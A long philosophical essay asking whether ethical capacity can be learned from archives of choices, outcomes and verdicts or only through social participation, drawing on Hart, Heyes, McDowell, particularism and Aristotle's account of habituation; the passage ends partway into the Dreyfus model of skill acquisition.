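# Can ethics be learned from records of choices and outcomes, or only by taking part in social life?

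## What is being asked, and the parts of an ethical capacity

Moral learning is the process by which someone comes to tell right from wrong and to act on the difference. Philosophers have argued about it since antiquity, and psychologists took it up in the twentieth century. Jean Piaget described children as moving from obedience to authority towards rules they hold as their own, and Lawrence Kohlberg developed that idea into a theory of stages. Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology, thought morality was simply the enactment of a society's rules. Researchers still disagree about whether morality is fundamentally a product of individual psychology or of social interaction, which *Morality* (Barrett, 2026), an encyclopedia entry for cognitive scientists, lists among the field's key questions. How people learn morality is also uncertain. Perhaps a learner can study what people did and what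 resulted, then apply what she learned to new cases. Or she may need to be present while people deal with one another, or deal with them herself.

Suppose one learner, the archivist, has read every recorded case of promising and its results, including who promised what, who kept their word, who was let down and how it harmed them. She has never made or received a promise. Another learner, the villager, has read nothing but grew up among people who promise. At six he broke his word to his brother and was reproached for it for a week, and at fifteen he waited two hours for a friend who never came. Then a case comes up that is new to them both. A man has promised to lend his car on Saturday, and on Friday he finds out that the borrower has lost his licence and means to drive anyway. Can the archivist say what the man should do? Could she explain why? If the promise were hers, would she care?

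Philosophers of law have developed this contrast in detail. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart distinguished people who accept a rule from people who only observe it from outside. Shapiro's *What Is the Internal Point of View?* distinguishes the positions this allows. One observer records only how often people comply and what sanctions follow when they don't. Another also describes the attitudes of those who live under the rule. Someone who accepts the rule conforms to it, criticises people who break it, regards such criticism as justified, and expresses it with words like "ought" and "wrong". An observer can report that Episcopalians accept a rule about men's hats in church, but someone who says "you ought to take off your hat" normally accepts the rule.

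Shapiro points out that a person can live inside a practice without accepting its rules. The "bad man" described by the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes is an insider, but he takes an interest in the law only to avoid its penalties. Shapiro adds that a person can accept a rule without thinking it morally right, since a judge may apply the law just to collect his salary. So growing up in the village does not guarantee that the villager accepts its rules or thinks them morally right. Hart himself, as a theorist, took the patient observer's position, which suggests that the archivist could describe much of what promising is for those who do it.

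### Judgement, understanding, motivation, accountability

The questions about the car were separate because an ethical capacity, meaning everything a competent moral agent has, contains several parts, and it is possible to have some without the others. *Moral judgement* is reaching correct or competent verdicts about cases, including new ones. *Moral understanding* is grasping why an act is right or wrong, well enough to explain it and apply the reason to other cases. *Moral motivation* is being moved to act by what one judges right. *Accountability* is being someone others can hold to moral demands, and who can hold others to them.

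People often make moral judgements without much understanding. Psychologists call it moral dumbfounding when someone holds a strong moral verdict but cannot give a basis for it, and Barrett cites this as support for the view that at least some moral judgement involves no conscious reflection. Hart's "puzzled man" is the reverse of the uncaring expert. He has the motivation but lacks the judgement, and will gladly do what the rules require if someone tells him what that is.

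Philosophers' usual example of moral judgement without motivation is the psychopath, who supposedly knows what morality demands but does not care, though it is less clear that anyone fits this description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* reports that some philosophers locate the psychopath's failure in motivation, while others think his grasp of moral considerations is itself superficial. The entry adds that the wholly unresponsive psychopath is something of a philosophical construct, because real people are impaired to varying degrees.

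Accountability differs from the other parts of an ethical capacity because it involves a relation to other people. P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment" starts from what people feel when someone wrongs them. Strawson argued that resentment goes with a demand for due regard. People drop this demand towards young children and some severely disturbed adults, and take what he called the objective attitude, in which they manage, treat or train them. A four-year-old may correctly judge that it was wrong to take her cousin's bucket, but nobody holds her accountable as they would her mother. Gary Watson explained that this is because a moral demand makes sense only if the person it is addressed to can understand it. R. Jay Wallace similarly reserved accountability for those who are at least candidates for an exchange of criticism and justification.

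Philosophers disagree about how far accountability depends on judgement. Susan Wolf imagines JoJo, whom an evil dictator raised to be a sadistic tyrant like himself. JoJo does what he wants and is happy to be the sort of person who wants it. Wolf argues that it may be unfair to hold him responsible, because he cannot fully appreciate that what he does is wrong. Others, including T. M. Scanlon, think blame can be appropriate even for someone who could not be expected to see that an act was wrong. A learner with hopeless judgement could therefore still be accountable on Scanlon's view, but not on Wolf's.

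### What an archive can hold, and what a village adds

What the archivist can learn depends on what her archive records. The simplest archive records only choices, for example that on Monday Ann told Ben she would mend his roof on Thursday, and on Thursday she went fishing. An archive of choices with outcomes adds that it rained, that Ben's grain spoiled, and that he stopped trading with Ann. An archive of verdicts records that the neighbours thought Ann had done wrong. An archive of verdicts with reasons also records why they thought so, for example because Ben had relied on what Ann told him and sent another roofer away. In each case, the archivist must extend what she learns from the entries to a situation that is not among them, a step called *projection*.

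The archivist could work out from choices and outcomes that people who break their word tend to lose trading partners. She is then in the position of an observer who logs compliance and sanctions, with the known weakness that such records can't separate motives when behaviour is the same. Some of Ann's neighbours keep promises for fear of losing custom and others because they promised, but their entries will match as long as they behave alike. Verdicts help with that, but they are evidence of what people consider good or bad, which Barrett calls the descriptive sense of "morality" and distinguishes from the normative sense, what actually is good or bad. If the village doesn't mind when promises to foreigners are broken, the archivist will learn not to mind either, and so may a villager.

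The alternatives to learning from records are two social routes, witnessing and participation. *Witnessing* is being present while others deal with one another, without taking part. *Participation* is acting among others who respond to what one does, and responding to them. *Enactivism is not interactionism* (De Jaegher and Di Paolo, 2013) gives a stricter account of what happens in participation. The paper comes from the enactive school, which studies how people make sense of things through their dealings with the world and with each other. It defines social interaction as a coupling that both parties regulate as they go, as when a listener moves closer to a speaker in a noisy room. Both parties affect the course of the interaction, but what either of them brings to it does not fully determine that course.

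By that standard, a boy who watches Ann apologise to Ben is a witness. He is taking part if he has to apologise himself, sees that Ben is unmoved and tries again in other words. The distinction is not always clear. If he giggles while watching Ann apologise and someone gives him a disapproving look, he has started taking part, and he may learn more from that look than from the apology.

### Learning about people and learning from them

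In *Is morality a gadget?*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2019) distinguishes between learning *from* others and learning *about* them. A learner learns from others when she acquires their competence, so that what she ends up with resembles what they know and causally depends on it. She learns about others when they are only the material she observes. This distinction casts doubt on the idea that records supply facts while social life supplies other people's moral competence. Heyes wanted to find out how far morality is a "gadget", something people inherit socially, as they inherit a recipe. She admits that after about a year in the literature she had not found out, and one reason she gives is that researchers keep conflating the two kinds of learning.

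Her clearest pair of examples, recognising faces and reading aloud, comes from outside ethics. People recognise a face by the overall arrangement of its features, and children acquire this skill only by seeing faces. They would acquire it just as well if the people they saw had all lost it through brain injury. To learn to read aloud, however, children must hear words while looking at the matching print, and only someone who can read will produce the right sounds at the right moment. The examples suggest testing a competence by asking whether a learner could still acquire it from people who lack it.

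Heyes then applies the distinction to Hindu children who learn to bow to their elders. In one scenario, adults tell the children to bow, perhaps push them gently into position, and explain that bowing shows respect. These children learn from the adults. In another, nobody comments, and the children watch and guess that people bow to anyone bigger, then revise the guess when they see a man bow to someone smaller. This is mostly learning about people, and it would work even if the adults bowed only because bowing got them what they wanted.

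In her last and most important variation, the children also watch how others react to their own attempts. People look pleased when a child bows to the right person, and look unhappy or turn away when he gets it wrong. If they react this way because they accept the norm, they have passed it on to him, even though nobody meant to teach him and he need not know why they frowned. Heyes describes this by saying that norms "leak". She cites a study by Chalik and Rhodes in which parents talked over a picture book with their children. The parents were as likely to say that one should help outsiders as members of one's own group. But they mentioned fairness more often when explaining why insiders deserved help, and so hinted, probably without noticing, that the obligation to insiders was stronger.

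Frowns and smiles can get a child to share her toys, but Heyes grants that this falls short of learning a general norm of sharing. Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy (2023) object to her later account of how norms develop. As they read her, the processes that children start with track only how often people do things and what follows, with no grasp of intentions or expectations. They think this is too limited to explain what young children can already do. If they are right, even a small child draws on more than the frequency of past frowns when she interprets one.

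The replacement test can also be applied to the archive. If the people of the village had kept their promises only from fear, the archivist's file of choices and outcomes would be much the same, and so would what she learned from it. But if the neighbours had reached their verdicts by drawing lots, the file of verdicts would be worthless to her. Good verdicts are useful to her because the people who gave them were competent, so she is learning from those people, at second hand and perhaps centuries later. She gets still more of their competence from their reasons, which show her which features of a case they thought relevant. Even the file of outcomes usually reflects someone's judgment about what matters, since somebody decided to record Ben's spoiled grain and not the colour of his hat. An archivist who learned to judge well from verdicts and reasons would show that one can learn ethics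 without taking part in social life, but not without relying on other people's moral competence.

### What "requires" can mean

The claim that ethics requires participation has several readings, and Aristotle's doctrine that people become just by doing just acts could fit any of them. The mildest is the developmental claim that human beings do in fact learn ethics by taking part. Evidence for this comes from observing children at home and at school, or from asking adults about the circumstances in which they learned their important moral lessons, as Grusec and colleagues have done. Heyes would like more such work, because computational models alone show only how morality could be learned.

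The necessity claim is that no learner could acquire the capacity without taking part in social life. Observing ordinary children cannot establish this, since they all take part, but one competent learner who never had would refute it. Among humans, the closest cases are people with missing or unusual social experience, though someone who grew up isolated and judges badly may also have lacked language or affection. Machines trained on recorded judgements are another possible test, but their records are full of other people's competence. A way of learning may also be possible in principle but not in practice. Heyes mentions bitter manioc, a root that West African children learn from adults to make safe by scraping, grating, washing and boiling. A novice could in principle discover the method alone, but she would almost certainly die of cyanide poisoning first. Similarly, a person who tried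 to discover the ethics of promising purely by trial and error might lose her friends before she succeeded.

According to the constitutive claim, having taken part in social life is part of what an ethical capacity is, just as having served is part of being a veteran. Someone who never served is not a veteran, even with every skill a veteran has. De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher (2010), in *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?*, allowed for a similar claim when they distinguished contextual, enabling and constitutive roles that interaction can play in understanding other people. Herschbach, in *On the role of social interaction in social cognition*, objects that they do not clearly separate these roles. The objection is fair, because it is hard to say what observation would show that interaction is part of an ability and not just a cause of it.

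In *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans*, Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami (2014) tried to test this experimentally. Pairs of participants moved avatars along an invisible virtual line, where each could touch three identical objects. Two of the objects moved with the partner, but the partner could feel the contact with only one of them, the partner's avatar. The researchers concluded that interaction can be constitutive of detecting another agent and of experiencing the other's presence. But detecting a partner is very different from understanding ethics, and the result concerns an interaction in progress, whereas the constitutive claim about ethics concerns a person's past.

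The deciding case for that claim is a thought experiment in which the archivist comes out of her library with exactly the villager's dispositions. She judges and explains as he does, keeps her word, and resents people who break theirs. Does she lack anything? Wolf's treatment of JoJo suggests not, because JoJo's upbringing matters to Wolf's argument only through the incompetence it caused. But John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that a responsible agent must own the psychological mechanism she acts on, and that this places conditions on her history. Someone who agrees with them could say that at least the archivist's accountability is incomplete when she first leaves the library. Experiments won't settle this disagreement, though they could show whether such an archivist is possible.

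De Jaegher and Di Paolo say critics misread their claim that interaction is necessary for at least some forms of social understanding as a claim that it is sufficient for all of them. In ethics, it is similarly easy to mistake a good argument that accountability requires other people for an argument that judgement does. Pairing each route with each part of the capacity produces twenty-four separate questions about whether a given route alone could give a learner a given part.

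| Route | Judgement | Understanding | Motivation | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of bare choices | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Record of choices with outcomes | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Record of verdicts | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Record of verdicts with reasons | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Witnessing | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Participation | ? | ? | ? | ? |

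## Whether past cases settle what is right in a new one

The archivist has every recorded promise, but the promise to lend the car is not among them. To say what the man should do on Friday, she has to extend the recorded cases to a new one. According to a well-known argument, she could not learn how to do this from any record, however long. The argument goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who used an example from arithmetic.

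### The pupil who adds two

A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and continues correctly to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that he is doing what he did before. It is hard to prove him wrong from his exercise book, because everything up to 1000 fits both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that". A longer run of numbers would not help, because some other rule would always fit the run so far and differ from "add 2" at the next step. If the teacher asks the pupil what his rule is, he will say "I'm adding 2", but he has applied those words to only a finite number of cases too.

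McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, uses this example against a common picture of moral knowledge, which treats understanding a rule as a mechanism in the mind that produces the right answers unless it breaks down. He replies that all our evidence for such a mechanism is compatible with the pupil later writing 1004, so the mechanism can't be what justifies our confidence that he won't. Philosophers disagree about how worrying this is. McDowell (1984) describes Crispin Wright's reading of Wittgenstein, on which nothing in our understanding of a concept rigidly fixes in advance what will count as applying it correctly. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell is less worried, because he thinks we are right to be confident about our pupils but mistaken about why. He quotes Stanley Cavell, who wrote that nothing ensures that people will project words into new contexts in the same way, but that they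 mostly do because they share interests and feelings, a sense of humour, and a sense of what resembles what and what counts as a rebuke.

The archivist and the villager both face this problem. Her files on promising fit the rule that people should keep promises unless keeping them endangers someone, but they also fit that rule with an added exception for Saturdays. He has met far fewer promises than she has read about, and they fit at least as many rules. If he judges new cases correctly and she does not, the reason can't be that his past cases determine the right answer and hers don't. He must have gained something besides cases from living in the village, or had it already.

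### Why McDowell thinks no rulebook would do

McDowell thinks that any reasonably adult moral outlook is *uncodifiable*, meaning that no finite set of rules that someone could apply mechanically would capture it. However carefully a person wrote down her code, a case would eventually turn up in which following it struck her as wrong, even though she had not changed her mind. He therefore rejects the view that a good person deduces what to do from general principles and the facts she notices. On that view, she knows that one ought to keep promises, notices that she promised to lend the car, and concludes that she ought to lend it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* traces McDowell's line of thought back to Aristotle, who held that moral generalisations are true only "for the most part".

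McDowell uses the pupil to remove what he calls a prejudice, the idea that a person can only be going on consistently if she is following a principle that someone could formulate. If even arithmetic depends on people finding the same continuation natural, then a moral judgement isn't suspect just because it depends on that too. The example doesn't prove that morality can't be codified, since "add 2" is as well codified as a rule can be and the pupil goes wrong anyway. The evidence for that claim is the familiar experience of drawing up a rule and then meeting its exception.

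McDowell replaces the code with a trained sensitivity, which he compares to perception. A woman on her way to a party hears that her friend is in trouble and could do with comforting, so she misses the party. She could have dwelt on how much she had looked forward to the evening, but she sees her friend's trouble as the fact that matters. McDowell thinks no ranking of concerns drawn up in advance could have picked out the fact that matters in every situation. He also argues that a person can't acquire such a sensitivity one virtue at a time. Someone who responded only to other people's feelings would go wrong whenever sparing one person's feelings meant denying another person her rights, so real kindness takes a grasp of fairness. If this is right, the archivist's collection is too narrow. An archive about promises may contain nothing about the danger of unlicensed drivers, and someone who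 understood promises but not that danger would hand an unlicensed driver the keys.

McDowell's account also connects judgement with motivation. He says that a courageous person does not weigh the danger against the reasons for standing firm, because once she sees what the situation requires, the danger no longer strikes her as any reason to run. Someone who saw the situation exactly as she does would therefore act as she does. On his account, a person who knows what is right but does something else has a clouded view of it. If the archivist gave the right answer about the car and didn't care, McDowell would say she had not fully seen why it was right. He sets this demanding standard only for virtue. He grants that people can judge one course better and take another, so the archivist could still have ordinary moral judgement without the motivation.

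### The outsider who doesn't see the point

McDowell took the argument further in a 1981 paper, "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following". Non-cognitivists hold that someone who makes a value judgement is expressing an attitude, not reporting a fact. Words like "cruel" seem to describe and evaluate at once. According to Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, non-cognitivists separate such a word into a description and an evaluation, and hold that a person could master the description by itself. An outsider could then learn which acts a community calls cruel, and correctly predict whether its members would call a new act cruel, without considering why they object to cruelty.

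McDowell doubted that she could. However long a list she made of acts that the community called cruel, there might be no way to group exactly those acts together in non-moral terms. Simon Blackburn named this *shapelessness*. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* collects examples philosophers have used to make it plausible. Margaret Little mentions kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party, all of which can be cruel, whereas the pain of a spinal tap is not. Simon Kirchin imagines an adult who won't share chocolate with a child. Refusing might be cruel, or it might be kind if the adult is worried about the child's teeth. But if someone has just hurt the child's feelings, sharing might be kinder. Kirchin thinks such variations could go on indefinitely.

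On Väyrynen's account, the outsiders who fail are those who lack the community's concept or do not try to engage with the concerns behind it. An outsider would not have to join the community to avoid this. An archivist with only bare choices to work from might be stuck in that position, since she could not learn from her files what anyone was concerned about. If the files included reasons, she could at least try to work out what people had against teasing.

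### The argument that there must be a pattern

The best-known reply is *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith 2000), which argues against moral particularists, who think that there are few or no true moral principles and that good judgement doesn't need them. In the paper's example, we learn that someone broke a promise and think he did wrong. Then we learn that he had to break it to save a life, and decide that he did right. Later we learn that many more people died because he broke it, and we return to our first verdict.

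Particularists can accept all of this, since they too think that circumstances change the moral significance of a broken promise. But the example also shows how closely moral verdicts follow non-moral information. Each time we changed our minds, we had learned something that could be stated without moral vocabulary, and someone who heard the whole story at once would presumably reach the last verdict directly. So a pattern may connect complete descriptions with verdicts even though "he broke a promise" doesn't settle the verdict by itself.

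*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) sets out Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument that the things a word applies to must share a pattern. People have limited time to learn, so nobody learns a word by meeting everything it applies to. A learner meets some examples, and after enough of them she can usually say whether the word applies to something new. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think the best explanation is that she has recognized something the examples and the new cases have in common. It may be enormously complicated, and she need not be able to say what it is.

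The common feature may also be a disjunction. Wittgenstein said that games have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities. Suppose there are just four games. The first two share a feature F1, the second and third share F2, and the third and fourth share F3. Then all four have the feature "F1 or F2 or F3". This is more informative than saying that each is one of the four, which is true of any four things, because someone who knows the three features can check whether a fifth game has any of them. Tsu accepts that this makes the proposal more than trivial, but he points out that nobody has produced the features that unite all games.

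Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue from the way people disagree about ethics. If someone defends abortion, others ask why he objects to infanticide, and if he opposes contraception as unnatural, they ask whether he objects to spectacles. These challenges assume that a moral word applies to an act because of what the act is like in other respects, so anyone who treats two similar acts differently owes an explanation. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think shapelessness is inconsistent with this assumption, because people would then be consistently applying the same word to acts with no pattern in common. Tsu answers that people do apply words consistently to very different things, as when they call both jadeite and nephrite "jade" although the two minerals differ in chemistry and structure. This example does not help shapelessness much, because a gemmologist could easily list the two minerals the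 word covers. His better reply is that the objection depends on some measure of how similar two acts are, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith have not supplied one.

Even if a pattern exists, the pupil's problem remains, because many other patterns agree with it on all the cases anyone has seen. In the story of the promise, the verdicts were wrong, right, wrong. They fit the rule that the man should do whatever costs fewer lives, but they also fit the silly rule that every new fact reverses the verdict. Suppose he breaks a promise and saves a life, but ruins a wedding. The first rule implies that he did right, and the silly rule implies that he did wrong. The three verdicts don't exclude the silly rule. Nobody takes it seriously because we already have some sense of which differences between cases could matter. Bayesian theories of learning represent this by giving some rules a higher probability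 than others before any evidence comes in. Jackson, Pettit and Smith give a good reason to think there is a pattern for the archivist to find, but they do not explain how she would know that she had found it.

### Learning from cases without rules

Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of particularism, seems to leave her even worse off. He holds that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. Nate Jackson (2016), in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, describes two of Dancy's examples. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but not if I find out that the lender stole it. Causing someone pain is normally a reason against an act, but Dancy didn't think it counted against pulling a sea urchin's spine from his daughter's heel, given that there was no painless way to do it. On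 his view, a person can't infer from the fact that something mattered in one case that it will matter in the same way in another.

Benedict Smith (*Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, 2006) thinks particularists need not treat each case as cut off from all the others. If they had to, all anyone could do is look at the case before her and see what it requires. The villager's memories of waiting two hours for a friend would then be as useless in a new case as the archivist's files.

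Dancy thinks that experience helps, as years of working on engines help a mechanic diagnose the next one. He discusses an argument about the Elgin Marbles, the Greek sculptures in the British Museum. Suppose a dishonest trustee sells a collector part of an orphan's estate for too little and keeps the money. When the orphan grows up, the collector ought to give the property back, so perhaps Britain ought to return the marbles to Greece. Dancy finds this a reasonable way to argue. On his account, thinking about the orphan reminds us of something that can matter, but it doesn't reveal a principle that covers both cases. A person with long experience of real and imagined cases has a checklist of such things to look for.

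Dancy adds that principles are less help with such comparisons than people expect. Even if we learned from the orphan's case that property must always be returned when certain facts hold, we could apply this to the marbles only if we knew that nothing else about them made a difference. But then we would already know everything that mattered about the marbles and would not need the orphan's case.

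But his account of the checklist leaves out a lot. The archivist may learn from a checklist that a borrower's competence sometimes matters, but she still has to decide whether it matters in this case. Jackson raises a different objection, that cases can change how a person assesses situations, not just remind her of things to check. Marcello Guarini, who has written on reasoning by analogy, thinks comparing cases requires more than particularists allow. Anyone who says the trustee's case resembles the British one in a relevant way is saying that some shared feature helps make an act right or wrong, and Guarini thinks this means accepting a modest sort of principle.

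Psychologists have found that people often sort things without applying a definition. In Eleanor Rosch's experiments, subjects took less time to identify a robin as a bird than to identify a penguin as one. She proposed that people learn the features of typical members of a category, which other members may lack. Dancy took this up as a model of how someone could learn a moral concept from cases, and Tsu uses it against Jackson, Pettit and Smith. Tsu also draws on John Horty's work on default reasoning. People who are told that Tweety is a bird infer that Tweety flies, and they withdraw the inference when they learn that Tweety is a penguin. Someone could similarly learn that people should keep their promises, and drop the conclusion when the borrower turns out to have lost his licence.

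In the 1990s the philosopher Paul Churchland applied the idea of prototypes to the brain. An artificial neural network learns to sort examples as training adjusts the strengths of the connections between its units, until similar examples produce similar patterns of activity. The network learns this without being given a rule, and often nobody can extract one from it afterwards. Churchland argued that people learn to recognise cruelty or a broken promise much as they learn to recognise faces, by forming prototypes from many examples, and that moral rules summarise only a small part of what they have learned.

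In 2006, Guarini trained small neural networks on brief descriptions of cases in which one person killed another or allowed him to die. The descriptions included details such as the motive or the consequences, and each act was labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The networks could then classify many cases that were not in the training set, although he had given them no moral principles. Guarini did not conclude that principles were dispensable, because people also notice when two of their verdicts conflict and revise one of them. He thought this was harder to do without identifying which feature made the difference.

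The experiment is good evidence that a learner can extend moral verdicts to new cases without a list of rules. It is weaker evidence that ethics can be learned from records, because Guarini had done the hardest part himself. He had decided to include motives and consequences in the descriptions and to leave out details such as the colour of the victim's coat. In McDowell's terms, he had already picked out the salient facts, and the networks only had to learn how these combined. The labels also came from someone with moral competence.

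Prototypes and networks don't really count against Jackson, Pettit and Smith either. A trained network turns non-moral descriptions into verdicts in a regular way, and if its verdicts are right, it has found the kind of complicated, unstated pattern they believe in. Tsu cites Jay Garfield's objection that people could learn a pattern only if it were short and clear, in which case it is odd that no one has written it down. But people recognise a cousin across a street without being able to say how, and networks learn similar distinctions from examples. This also shows that McDowell could be right about uncodifiability and wrong about shapelessness. Tsu says that uncodifiability entails shapelessness, because if right acts had a non-moral feature in common, it would give us a principle. That follows only if someone could state the feature in a usable form, and it could be much too complicated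 for that.

### Cruelty, jokes and tin openers

Blackburn had replied to McDowell in 1981 by accepting shapelessness and denying that it caused non-cognitivists any trouble. People are complicated, and it would not be surprising if the things that provoked a shared reaction in them, such as the things they find funny, had nothing else in common. If cruel acts are united by how people react to them, they will look like a jumble to anyone who ignores the reaction. On this view the archivist needs either to share the villagers' reactions or to be able to predict them well, and Blackburn's reply does not imply that she must have lived among the villagers to do either.

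Blackburn also held that someone can fully understand a moral word and still apply it badly. Väyrynen quotes him as saying that deciding which moral quality an act has "means moralizing, and bad people moralize badly, but need not be confused". So even if an archivist could perfectly predict what the villagers would call cruel, she would have to make her own moral judgements to find fault with them.

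Väyrynen argues that shapelessness, if it exists, has little to do with ethics in particular. It may be impossible to say which things are painful without using "painful" or a similar word, and philosophers have struggled to define even "horse" or "red" in other terms. Biologists classify anatomical structures by their role in an organism's development and functioning. Such a structure can survive changes in the underlying genes and molecules, so a list of molecules may not show what the structures have in common. Väyrynen adds that he has found no direct argument in the literature that evaluative words are shapeless, since McDowell argued only that nothing rules it out.

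McDowell's defenders might welcome the comparison, since he thought that even arithmetic depended on a shared practice. But then the argument gives no special reason to think that ethics has to be learned by taking part in social life. The archivist can already add, so she has had enough of whatever shared practice addition requires.

McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, use tin openers as a comparison. Tin openers are physical objects, but they are not a category in physics. Some have wheels and others have blades, but all are for opening tins. Someone who didn't know about tins could study a drawerful of openers and still be unable to say whether the next gadget was one. Telling her about tins would probably be enough to fix this, without a long apprenticeship in a kitchen.

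Tsu's own example suggests that moral concepts can sometimes be explained in the same way. He imagines an elderly man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. Chinese people recognise this as filial piety, but a foreigner might watch it several times and not understand why they call it that. Tsu concludes that the foreigner lacks the necessary form of life. But in the traditional story that the example recalls, the old man plays like a child so that his parents will not feel how old they have become. Many foreigners will begin to understand once they have read that explanation. They may still misjudge the next case of filial piety, but they will have learned something from a written reason that they did not learn by watching repeatedly.

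### What would make a shared life necessary

If McDowell is right about uncodifiability, the archivist can't learn ethics by reducing her files to a list of rules. She could still learn it from them in some other way, as the networks did on a small scale. To rule that out, we would have to show that the files don't give her an adequate sense of which cases are alike, that she can't have been born with one, and that people acquire that sense only by living among others who have it.

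McDowell comes closest to this when he describes moral teaching. A teacher tells or shows the pupil what to do in a few instances and says a little about why, and the pupil then manages new instances alone. If the pupil had learned a formula, he would have had to guess it, since his teacher never stated it and couldn't have. McDowell thinks it makes better sense to say that the teaching changes which similarities the pupil notices, and that it can do so "against a background of common human nature and shared forms of life".

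That phrase combines two very different things, human nature and a shared form of life. The archivist already has human nature. If human nature is what makes saving a life seem relevant and the day of the week irrelevant, she can bring it to her reading, and the villager's upbringing gives him no advantage on this point. The argument supports learning in the village only if the shared form of life also shapes what seems relevant, and McDowell does not try to say how much it does. He remarks near the end of *Virtue and Reason* that he has hardly discussed how people acquire virtue. Most of the teaching he describes could also go into an archive, which can hold examples and explanations. An archive could not hold a teacher who notices that a particular pupil has misunderstood, but McDowell does not argue that a pupil needs one.

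What makes a judgement correct is also different from what a learner has to do to get it right. If the shared interests and feelings Cavell describes are part of what makes it correct to call something a rebuke, then there can be rebukes only if some people share a life. But someone who hasn't lived with those people might still be able to recognise a rebuke. Similarly, the way Romans spoke and wrote determined what was good Latin, but a classicist who has never met a Roman can still spot a mistake in a newly written Latin sentence.

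The classicist, however, grew up speaking a language, and this may matter more than anything else in the comparison. In a footnote, McDowell allows that a person can appreciate what it is like to be inside a way of thinking without being inside it, if it is close enough to one of her own. An archivist from another town, where people lent horses instead of cars, could understand the village in this way. An archivist who had never dealt with anybody might lack any way of thinking that the village's could be close to, and McDowell doesn't settle whether her reading could give her one.

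## Arguments that moral learning needs practice and other people's responses

Some older arguments in the villager's favour are based on experiences he has had and the archivist hasn't, rather than on rules or how cases resemble one another. The villager has kept promises when he didn't feel like it, he has seen his brother's face after breaking one, and people have demanded that he explain himself.

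### Becoming just by doing just acts

McDowell said little about how people acquire the sensitivity he described. Aristotle had said much more in *Nicomachean Ethics*. He argued in Book II.1 that virtues of character come from habit and that nobody has them by nature, because training can't change what a thing does by nature. His example was a stone, which naturally moves downwards and can't be taught to rise, even if someone throws it into the air ten thousand times. He thought people acquire virtues as they acquire crafts. They become builders by building and lyre-players by playing the lyre, and "we become just by doing just acts".

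In Book I.3 of the Nicomachean Ethics, Aristotle warned that young people get little from lectures on ethics. They lack experience of the actions the lectures discuss, and they tend to follow their feelings, so they won't act on what they hear. He thought the same of older people with youthful characters. In Book VI.8 he added that a young person can be a good mathematician but can't have practical wisdom, the ability to work out what to do in particular circumstances, because it takes years of experience with particular cases. He also observed that a boy who follows a proof sees that its conclusion is true, but may repeat a wise saying about life without conviction.

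Some of this doesn't apply to the archivist. She may be sixty and even-tempered, and she has read about more cases than anyone in the village has lived through. The comparison with mathematics doesn't show that ethics is special in needing practice, since a young mathematician also has to work through many problems. The remark about conviction is more worrying. She can write that Ann should have mended Ben's roof, and every verdict in the archive may agree, but she may believe it only in the way the boy believes his wise saying.

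Aristotle argued, roughly, that a just person does just acts willingly and because they are just, and that people become like that only by doing such acts. In Book II.4 he considered the objection that anyone who does just acts seems to be just already, as anyone who writes grammatically seems to know grammar. He answered that a person can write a grammatical sentence by luck, or because someone else told him what to write. Similarly, a child who gives back a toy because her father told her to has done something just, but not as a just person would. A just person knows what she is doing, chooses it for its own sake and acts from a settled character. Aristotle then criticised people who talk about virtue instead of practising it, comparing them to patients who listen carefully to their doctor but do nothing he tells them to.

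This explains how the child can start, but not how giving back toys on her father's orders could make her care about justice. Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on learning to be good*, thinks that Aristotle's answer was pleasure. The child's parents tell her that sharing is just, and they make sure she shares. In time she comes to enjoy sharing because it is just. Burnyeat thinks that enjoying an act for this reason means valuing it for this reason, so she has now found out for herself that her parents were right. She can say she has learned that sharing is just, and mean more by it than a child who only takes her parents' word for it.

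Burnyeat contrasts learning by practice with induction from a series of instances, which is how the archivist learns. But he doesn't think practice is enough. Aristotle distinguished knowing that an act is just from understanding why it is. Practice teaches the child that sharing is just, but she needs further teaching to understand why. Aristotle meant his lectures for people who already knew which acts were just but not why. On this reading, the archivist would benefit more from her files if she had first learned to share.

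Burnyeat's explanation works only if learners come to enjoy acting well. In *To Become Good* (1998), Howard Curzer denies that they typically do. A greedy child who has to give away half her cake mostly notices that she has less of it. Curzer thinks that even virtuous people often don't find virtuous acts pleasant, and that on Aristotle's view learners make progress because of various pains that go with acting badly. Burnyeat could reply that, as he says himself, learning to enjoy sharing takes time. But then something else has to keep the child sharing until she enjoys it. Some of the pains Curzer describes would do that, and the most familiar ones, such as punishment and shame, usually involve other people.

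Margaret Hampson proposes another answer in *The Learner’s Motivation and the Structure of Habituation in Aristotle*. She argues that learners needn't start with good motives, because doing virtuous acts lets them discover something that can change their motives. On her account, they wouldn't discover it by observing others. If so, the archivist would miss it, because she only observes others. But this is a claim about human psychology, which Aristotle's authority can't establish. It is also hard to say in advance what a very good description of sharing would fail to convey.

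Even if learners must practise, they may not need anyone to respond to them. A lyre-player can practise alone, and so can someone trying to drink less. Justice and generosity need a recipient, but a woman who sent anonymous gifts for thirty years would get plenty of practice at generosity without anyone responding to her.

### Whether experts need reasons

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an engineer, took the comparison with crafts further by describing five stages in acquiring a skill. A novice follows rules that can be applied without experience, such as changing gear at a set speed when learning to drive. With practice she notices features of the situation that the rules leave out, and learns which to attend to. An expert usually sees what to do and does it without applying rules or deliberating.

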